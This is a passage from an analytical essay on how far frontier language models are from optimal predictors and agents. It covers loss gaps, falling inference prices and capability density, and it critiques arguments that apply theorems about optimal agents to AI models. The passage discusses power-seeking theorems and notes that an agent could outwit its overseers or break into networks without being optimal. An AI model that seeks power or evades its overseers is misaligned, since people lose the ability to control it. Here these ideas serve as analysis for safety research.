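If OpenAI's measurements are comparable, GPT-4's loss on this kind of code was at least 0.15 nats above an achievable loss. A later model reaches 0.76, and the Bayes-optimal predictor must do at least as well, so GPT-4's reducible loss was at least the difference between the two models' losses. This holds whatever the irreducible loss is and however OpenAI trained the later model. It assumes that the later model would do about as well on other code of the same kind, and has not simply learned from material that closely resembles these files.

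OpenAI's series doesn't show how far GPT-4 was from the best predictor for its inference budget, because it gives neither parameter counts nor FLOPs per token. If the later model uses no more FLOPs per token than GPT-4, GPT-4 was at least 0.15 nats above the bounded optimum for its budget. If the later model uses ten times as many, the additional computation may account for the entire improvement. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model with ten times as many parameters has 55% less reducible loss. That would be enough to lower GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats without any improvement in the recipe, as long as the irreducible loss is below about 0.64 nats.

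Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. That would show how efficiently OpenAI uses its training budget, but two models with the same training budget can still need very different amounts of compute for inference.

We could learn more from two models with the same loss if we knew how many FLOPs per token each used. GPT-5.5, for example, has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5.5 used a fifth as many FLOPs per token, we would know that GPT-4.5 used at least five times as many as it needed to reach that loss. OpenAI has not published this figure for either model.

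### What a given score costs

Prices are public even for models whose size is secret. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

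Their most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, o3 could reach that score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

A price depends on more than the amount of computation:

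price per answer = FLOPs per answer × cost per FLOP × mark-up

Only the first factor is relevant to whether a better program exists for the same inference budget. The second falls when chips get cheaper or providers keep them busier. The third depends on competition, and can be below 1 if a company sells at a loss. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. If so, part of the early fall comes from the mark-up shrinking and is not evidence about the model.

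Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these factors. For models available between April 2024 and late 2025, they combined historical prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but write very long answers. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

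Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models. Any company can offer these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found an improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

If this figure measures FLOPs, a model that once used the fewest FLOPs per answer at its level still used at least three times as many as necessary, because a program that matched its score with a third as many appeared a year later. If the same rate held for two years, the lower bound would be nine times. These bounds apply to a per-answer budget because the calculation counts every token the model writes.

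The threefold figure probably includes some savings that don't come from using fewer operations. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost of each operation, and better software for running models reduces the time chips waste. The rate also varies greatly with the level of performance. Before any correction for hardware, the price of achieving a score in the highest GPQA Diamond range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Since hardware also became cheaper, the reduction in FLOPs at the low end must have been small. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the data were so sparse that Gundlach and colleagues could not rule out zero progress.

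In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's own parameter count. They estimate that the highest density among open models doubles about every three and a half months, or increases almost 11-fold a year.

For dense models, higher density means fewer FLOPs per token at the same performance, and neither chip prices nor competition affects it. Longer training alone can't sustain such a trend. The Chinchilla fits imply that even unlimited data could shrink a compute-optimal model only seven- to tenfold at constant loss, and density growing at this rate would exceed both limits within a year. The rest of the growth would have to come from better data, better designs, distillation, or training that raises benchmark scores without improving prediction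 in general. Density also doesn't account for answer length, so a small model that has to write five times as much as a larger one may not use less computation.

| Source | What it measures at a fixed score | Rate of improvement | Main reasons it may differ from FLOPs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Price per question | 13-fold a year | Hardware prices, mark-up |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best models | Price of running the benchmark | 5- to 10-fold a year | Hardware prices, mark-up |
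| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | The same, after removing the fall in hardware prices | 3-fold a year | Lower precision, better software for running models |
| Xiao and colleagues | Number of parameters | Almost 11-fold a year | Length of answers, mixtures of experts |

The third row comes closest to the inference problem, but it still compares scores on particular tests. A cheap new model that matches an old one on GPQA Diamond is a better program for that exam, but it may still be worse at predicting text or at other kinds of work.

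Although the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best models stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Developers have been using the savings to reach higher scores, so the inference budget of the leading models has not stayed fixed as their performance improved.

### Capability at a constant loss

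Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models shows capability rising while loss stays constant, as does the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. He used 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. All test texts were newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers.

He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its base model. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It predicts that a model released a year after another with the same loss will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight scores rose over the same period.

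Loss still matters, because the other half of the improvement is associated with lower losses. Ivanov's estimate changed more when he used models from only one developer, but 52% always remained within the margin of error.

The gains that loss doesn't measure also depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. In that test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

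Loss alone therefore can't rank models by how capable they are as agents. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing the letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable at almost any task. Suppose instead that the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in ten billion, and that one token in a thousand contains a Z. Its loss on each of them is 23 nats, which adds about 0.023 nats to its average loss. That is as much as OpenAI's base models improved in a year before 2026, yet users might hardly notice the difference.

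Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a model's performance as an agent could improve enormously without any change in its loss.

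## Arguments that treat frontier models as near-optimal agents

Theorists have proved a good deal about optimal agents, for example that they tend to keep their options open and that they must learn how their environment works. It is tempting to apply these results directly to leading AI models. An argument for doing so has five steps:

1. Frontier models are compute-optimal.
2. A compute-optimal model is the best possible for the computation it uses.
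3. The best predictor for its computation is a bounded-optimal agent.
4. Theorems prove that optimal agents have some property X.
5. Therefore frontier models have X.

Each work discussed below makes one or two steps of the argument, usually under stated conditions. The full argument appears only when a reader combines the steps and drops the conditions.

### Two meanings of "best" and two of "optimal"

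Step 1 is only roughly true, since developers overtrain most of their small models. It is more plausible that leading models come near the lowest loss anyone has reached with their training budgets. But that loss drops whenever someone finds better data or a better recipe, so it is not the lowest possible for the budget.

Step 2 switches from the training budget to the inference budget. For a fixed inference budget, a compute-optimal model is not the best model of its own size, because about a fifth to a half of its reducible loss is a training gap. A defender could instead count training and inference together and compare the model only with others from the same recipe. Step 2 would then be true almost by definition, but the argument would fail at step 4, because the theorems there compare an agent with every possible policy.

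The argument has a less obvious gap between steps 3 and 4. The theorems compare an agent with the best possible policy, regardless of how much computation that policy needs, so a bounded-optimal agent can still fall far short. In Russell and Subramanian's three-rule example, the bounded-optimal program had an expected quality of 0.25, while an agent that could run the most accurate rule instantly would get 0.7. The bounded-optimal agent's regret is therefore 64% of the achievable value. Bounded optimality is not enough to satisfy the premises of these theorems.

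### A perfect predictor of imperfect choices

Step 3 also treats good predictions as good decisions. Suppose that people who face a certain software fault try one of two repairs. Repair A never works and repair B always does, but 60% of the people in the training text try A. The Bayes-optimal predictor gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, because that is what people do. We can turn this predictor into an agent in two ways, and compare both with an agent that nearly always chooses B:

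| How the agent acts | Loss on the text, in nats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the Bayes-optimal probabilities | 0.67 | 40% |
| Takes the action with the highest Bayes-optimal probability | 0.67 | 0% |
| Chooses B with a probability of 0.99 | 2.77 | 99% |

The predictor with no reducible loss makes a poor agent, and the best agent is a terrible predictor of the text.

A good predictor may still contain the information that B works. If the prompt describes a repair that succeeded, the Bayes-optimal probability of B rises to 1. Low loss is therefore some evidence that a model contains knowledge a developer could use to build a good agent, but it does not show how well the model acts by default.

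*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay on what models trained to predict text might become, makes the same distinction. Its "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of optimality, up to the limit of the model's own power. This contradicts step 3, because a better predictor does not have to predict better agents, and the people in the training text rarely pursue their own goals optimally.

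In the example, reinforcement learning after pretraining would push the model towards repair B and away from accurate prediction of the text. The finished agent may act much better than its base model, but pretraining scaling laws do not measure how close reinforcement learning comes to the highest reward that any policy could earn.

Acting also changes what the model reads. As *Simulators* points out, a model does not influence its own prompts during pretraining, so the loss covers only contexts the model did not write. An agent's context includes its own earlier actions, and one mistake can lead to situations that were rare in the training text. Reinforcement learning helps because it trains the model on its own outputs, but only on the tasks the developer includes.

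### What a small average loss guarantees

Suppose that a model's reducible loss is 0.1 nats per token, lower than Chinchilla's estimated 0.157. One way to measure how far its predictions can be from the true ones is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

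When a model's loss is 0.1 nats above the floor, the average distance is at most √0.05, or about 0.22. A model could give a probability of 0.72 to events that happen half the time, and its loss would be only slightly more than 0.1 nats above the floor.

Agents usually need many tokens to complete a task, and KL divergences add up over a sequence. An excess of 0.1 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 100 tokens, for which Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.24 on the total variation distance. That distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from 20 tokens onward. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^−KL), never exceeds 1, but at 10 nats it is 0.99998.

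A useful guarantee would require a far smaller loss. Suppose a model imitates an expert on a 100-token task, and we want to be certain that its success rate is within 5 percentage points of the expert's. By Pinsker's inequality, a total divergence of at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats is enough. This is 0.00005 nats per token, which is 2,000 times lower than 0.1.

Real models do much better than these guarantees, partly because much of their loss comes from harmless choices of wording. We know this from testing them on tasks, since we can't tell from the loss alone whether a model will succeed at them.

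The average loss can also hide large errors in rare contexts, as in Li and Teng's example. If the next token is certain but a model gives it a probability of 0.7%, its loss on that token is 5 nats. If one context in 10,000 is like this, these errors add 0.0005 nats to the average loss. Yet an agent whose work depends on such contexts would fail almost every time it reached one.

A lower loss does not always mean more accurate predictions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) compared several predictors on the output of 48 short programs. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to continue the sequence for another 64. Context Tree Weighting had a log loss of 0.81 per bit and a small transformer had 6.89, but both predicted about 54% of the bits correctly.

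### Arguments from the limit of prediction

A limit argument describes what a model would be like if its loss fell as far as possible, and doesn't rely on the losses of current models. In *Simulators*, janus writes that if the loss on new text keeps falling, the model must in the limit learn to predict every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and goal-directed behaviour. Janus makes this claim "putting aside whether the current paradigm can approach it", and accepts that the loss may never get that low.

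With this condition, the argument is sound, but it is about the Bayes-optimal predictor. Some of that predictor's abilities, such as instant factoring, may be impossible even for the bounded-optimal predictor.

At any loss above the floor, there are far fewer patterns that a model must have learned. A model that misses the pattern in the rare contexts described above has a reducible loss of at least 0.0005 nats, so we can prove from the average loss alone that a model has learned at least part of this pattern only if its reducible loss is below that. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.0005 nats along the compute-optimal path would take about 10¹⁴ times Chinchilla's training compute.

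Better training recipes would reduce this figure, and models learn many rare patterns long before their average loss is low enough to prove it. The limit argument is a good reason to look for these abilities as models improve, but it cannot be used to determine which of them a particular model already has.

### Comparisons with Solomonoff induction

Some authors compare language models with Solomonoff induction, which assigns a string x the probability M(x), called the Solomonoff prior. M(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x, where ℓ is a program's length in bits.

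Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates this prior. They build a set of programs from the model. Each one contains a compressed code for x, which the model can decode, and a random seed for generating a continuation. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the code. Adding up the weights of these programs gives a computable quantity M̄(x). Since other programs also produce x,

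M̄(x) ≤ M(x)

Training shortens the code, which raises M̄(x), and Wan and Mei conclude that M̄(x) approaches M(x). However, Zenil and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't limit the remaining gap, and that a lower bound can keep rising without converging to M(x).

The distance can be large. A program of a few thousand bits can print the first million binary digits of pi, but a language model that can only guess the digits needs about a million bits to encode them. If training reduced the model's loss from 1 bit per digit to 0.99, M̄(x) would become 2^10,000 times as large, but the code would still be hundreds of times longer than the program.

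The second theorem in the paper is about predicting the next token after a context of length t:

M(next token) ≈ M̄(next token) ≈ t²/(4(t + 1)²) × P(next token)

All three are probabilities given the context, and P is the probability the model assigns. The factor in front of P is the same for every token, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The second approximation then means only that programs built from a model make the same predictions as the model. The same derivation works for an untrained model that gives every token an equal probability.

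Any claim that a trained model is good at induction therefore depends on the first approximation, M ≈ M̄. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei state this approximation as an assumption in a later version of their work.

The construction also makes the model's weights part of the machine that runs the programs, so the weights do not count towards the programs' length. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, this leaves out 1.1 trillion bits.

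Wan and Mei also used their theory to choose worked examples for prompts. Examples on which the model was least confident led to higher accuracy than those on which it was most confident. Qwen2.5-3B recognised spam with 90.1% accuracy instead of 76.6%, though in one other case the difference was only 0.1 points. The method seems useful, but many theories of learning would also predict that hard examples teach more than easy ones.

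Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make a more cautious comparison. They prove that if Solomonoff induction has access to all the information an observer already has, another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. The theorem allows unlimited time and memory, and they do not address the trade-off between computation and data.

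They cite evidence, including Wan and Mei's argument, that frontier systems "roughly approximate" this ideal, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. They propose using the ideal as a baseline for studying where real systems fall short, whether because of limited computation or for other reasons. This use does not require real systems to be close to the ideal.

Ebtekar and colleagues also recall why no computable predictor can be near-optimal on all data. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which the next bit is always the one it assigns lower probability, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step. A second program can run the predictor and confidently predict the opposite bit, with almost no loss and in about the same time. A claim that a model is near-optimal therefore has to specify the kind of data.

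Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on a very simple kind of data, sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture of predictors that gives KT a weight of 0.1 never needs more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 extra bits to encode a whole sequence, compared with KT alone.

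Every model fell further behind than that on at least one sequence of 24 digits. The best model was 4.5 bits behind on its worst sequence, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst model 128 bits. Guessing uniformly would lose only 38 bits in total on 24 digits.

The 3.32-bit limit depends on the weight chosen for KT in the mixture. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind KT, which a mixture that gave KT a smaller weight would also do. For these three models, the test therefore rules out the mixture with the chosen weight, but not every mixture.

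The results are better evidence that the models are not bounded-optimal. Mixing KT into the median model with a weight of 1/1,000 would take only a few extra operations per digit. It would add at most 0.0014 bits to the loss on any digit sequence and save at least 26 bits on the model's worst sequence. The average loss on digit sequences would therefore fall if more than about one sequence in 18,000 resembled the worst one.

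### Power-seeking without optimality

In 2021, Turner and colleagues studied finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between finitely many states and earns a reward that depends on the state. They assumed that the agent follows an optimal policy for the reward function it is given. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), they found that optimal policies tend to seek power by keeping options open and staying alive.

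Suppose, for example, that an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which leads to a choice of three. If the rewards are assigned at random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent goes right in three quarters of the possible reward orderings.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces the theorem's assumption of exact optimality, which no real model satisfies, with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, this means that changing the agent's reward function redirects it towards different outcomes. For example, an agent that always picks the second-best outcome never acts optimally, but the second-best outcome is also on the right in three quarters of cases. The paper's result covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

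That leaves open what training produces. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". We cannot tell from a language model's loss whether reinforcement learning has produced such a policy. The prediction also covers only most reward functions, so the one a developer chooses may be an exception.

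### World models and regret

Several theorems assume low regret instead of exact optimality. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact for optimal agents, and when regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

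The theorem covers tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as classification. It could therefore apply to a text predictor, but not to an agent whose actions change its environment.

A low loss on ordinary text does not satisfy the premise. For example, a predictor can learn to forecast rain from a barometer because low readings and rain occur together. If someone then pushes the needle down by hand, the best forecast ignores the reading. The predictor can't learn this from the correlation alone, which would be the same if low readings caused rain. It can therefore be Bayes-optimal for the original data and still fail after the change.

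Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do act on their environment. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

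√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Goal length n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 |

Even if the agent in the third row achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal of up to 1,001 steps, its policy must contain a fairly accurate model of the environment. In the last row, the error could be almost five times the true probability, so even a good agent may not have learned about rare events.

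This conclusion thus doesn't require near-optimality, and near-optimality isn't always enough to support it. Richens and colleagues also construct an agent that is optimal for every goal about the immediate next state, but whose policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The length and variety of the goals matter more than how close the agent is to optimal.

Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. It shows only that the policy contains the information, which the agent might not use to plan.

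### When average success is enough

Defenders can reply that regret theorems need only approximate optimality. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) provides the best support for this. Its theorems require low regret only on average over a specified family of tasks, and they cover agents that act partly at random.

The proofs turn tasks into bets. For example, an agent might have to bet on whether an action will lead to a particular state at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. If one bet wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent with a regret of 0.05 can choose the worse bet at most 5.6% of the time. If the chances are 52% and 48%, it can choose the worse bet up to 65% of the time. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can distinguish bets with clearly different odds, but not that it can distinguish bets with similar odds.

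For one choice of the constants in Nayebi's theorem, the average error of the recovered transition probabilities is at most

1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret

plus a small term that shrinks as 1/n. With n = 10,000 and an average regret of 0.05, the two main terms add up to 0.092. Longer tasks reduce the first term but not the second. When an agent reaches a minimum standard on every goal, long goals can make up for a high failure rate. If we know only its average regret, they cannot.

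Experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that average regret is informative in practice. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. But when an agent's average regret was low, the model recovered from it was still accurate on average, and the model's error shrank roughly as 1/√n.

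Agents usually see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to this case, but gives an example where it must fail. If every state looks the same to the agent, the optimal policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so no one can recover them from the policy. Nayebi instead proves that, under partial observability, the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

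This reply is convincing, and it makes compute-optimality irrelevant. Regret has an upper bound even though no one knows the best success rate achievable on a realistic task. No success rate can exceed 1, so an agent that succeeds at an average rate of p has an average regret of at most 1 − p. A success rate of 95% on the right family of tasks therefore guarantees an average regret of at most 0.05, however the developer divided the training budget.

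The difficulty is finding the right tasks. The theorem's premise is about performance on a set of bets about the transitions of a finite environment, so a high score on a software benchmark does not satisfy it. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

### The direction of change

Even if we don't know how far frontier models are from the optimum, one can still argue that the properties of optimal agents should become more pronounced with scale. More training compute lowers the reducible loss, and the error bounds in the world-model theorems tighten as regret falls and goals get longer.

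The evidence for falling loss is strong, but a predictor with lower loss can make worse decisions. In the two-repair example, a predictor that gives each repair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats. When its probabilities improve to 0.6 and 0.4, its loss falls to 0.673 nats, but its success rate when sampling drops from 50% to 40%.

Likewise, lower regret does not imply more of the properties in the theorems. The limits on a world model's error are upper bounds, so an agent's actual error can rise while the bound falls. In the power-seeking example, an agent that improves from the second-best outcome to the best goes right just as often as before. An argument from direction therefore needs evidence that the property itself increases with scale, preferably from measurements in models of several sizes.

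### Better than humans and far from optimal

Many conclusions about advanced AI do not require models to be near-optimal. Stockfish is far stronger than any human chess player, yet it still improved when it could divide its search time more freely. A recent OpenAI model has produced major results in mathematics, although no one knows how far its loss is from the lowest possible.

Whether an agent could outwit its overseers or break into a computer network depends on how capable it is relative to the overseers or the network's defences. An agent can succeed at either while wasting most of its computation. Near-optimality would not guarantee success either, because even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child.

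Evidence that a model is far from optimal is therefore not reassuring, because a better program may exist, and the model's abilities could then grow within the same inference budget.

### The argument restated

A valid version of the five-step argument starts from behaviour:

1. An agent succeeds at an average rate of at least p on a specified family of tasks.
2. Its average regret on that family is therefore at most 1 − p.
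3. A theorem proves that any agent with this regret on these tasks has property X, to within some error.
4. Therefore the agent has X, to within that error.

The arguments in this section fare differently when we restate them with the premises they actually need:

| Argument | Premise it needs | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of prediction | A reducible loss close to zero | Sound for the limit, but does not establish what current models have learned |
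| Solomonoff induction | A bound on the distance from the ideal, for a stated kind of data | Useful as a baseline, but no one has proved such a bound for language models |
| Power-seeking | A policy that changes its outcomes when its reward function changes | Survives without optimality, but depends on what reinforcement learning produces |
| Causal models | Low regret across many changes to the environment | Survives where someone has tested the agent under such changes |
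| World models | Low regret on long and varied goals | Survives best, because average success can be enough |

None of these premises involves how a developer divided the training budget. If two agents have the same success rate on a family of tasks, the same regret theorem applies to both, even if one is compute-optimal and the other took a hundred times as much compute to train.
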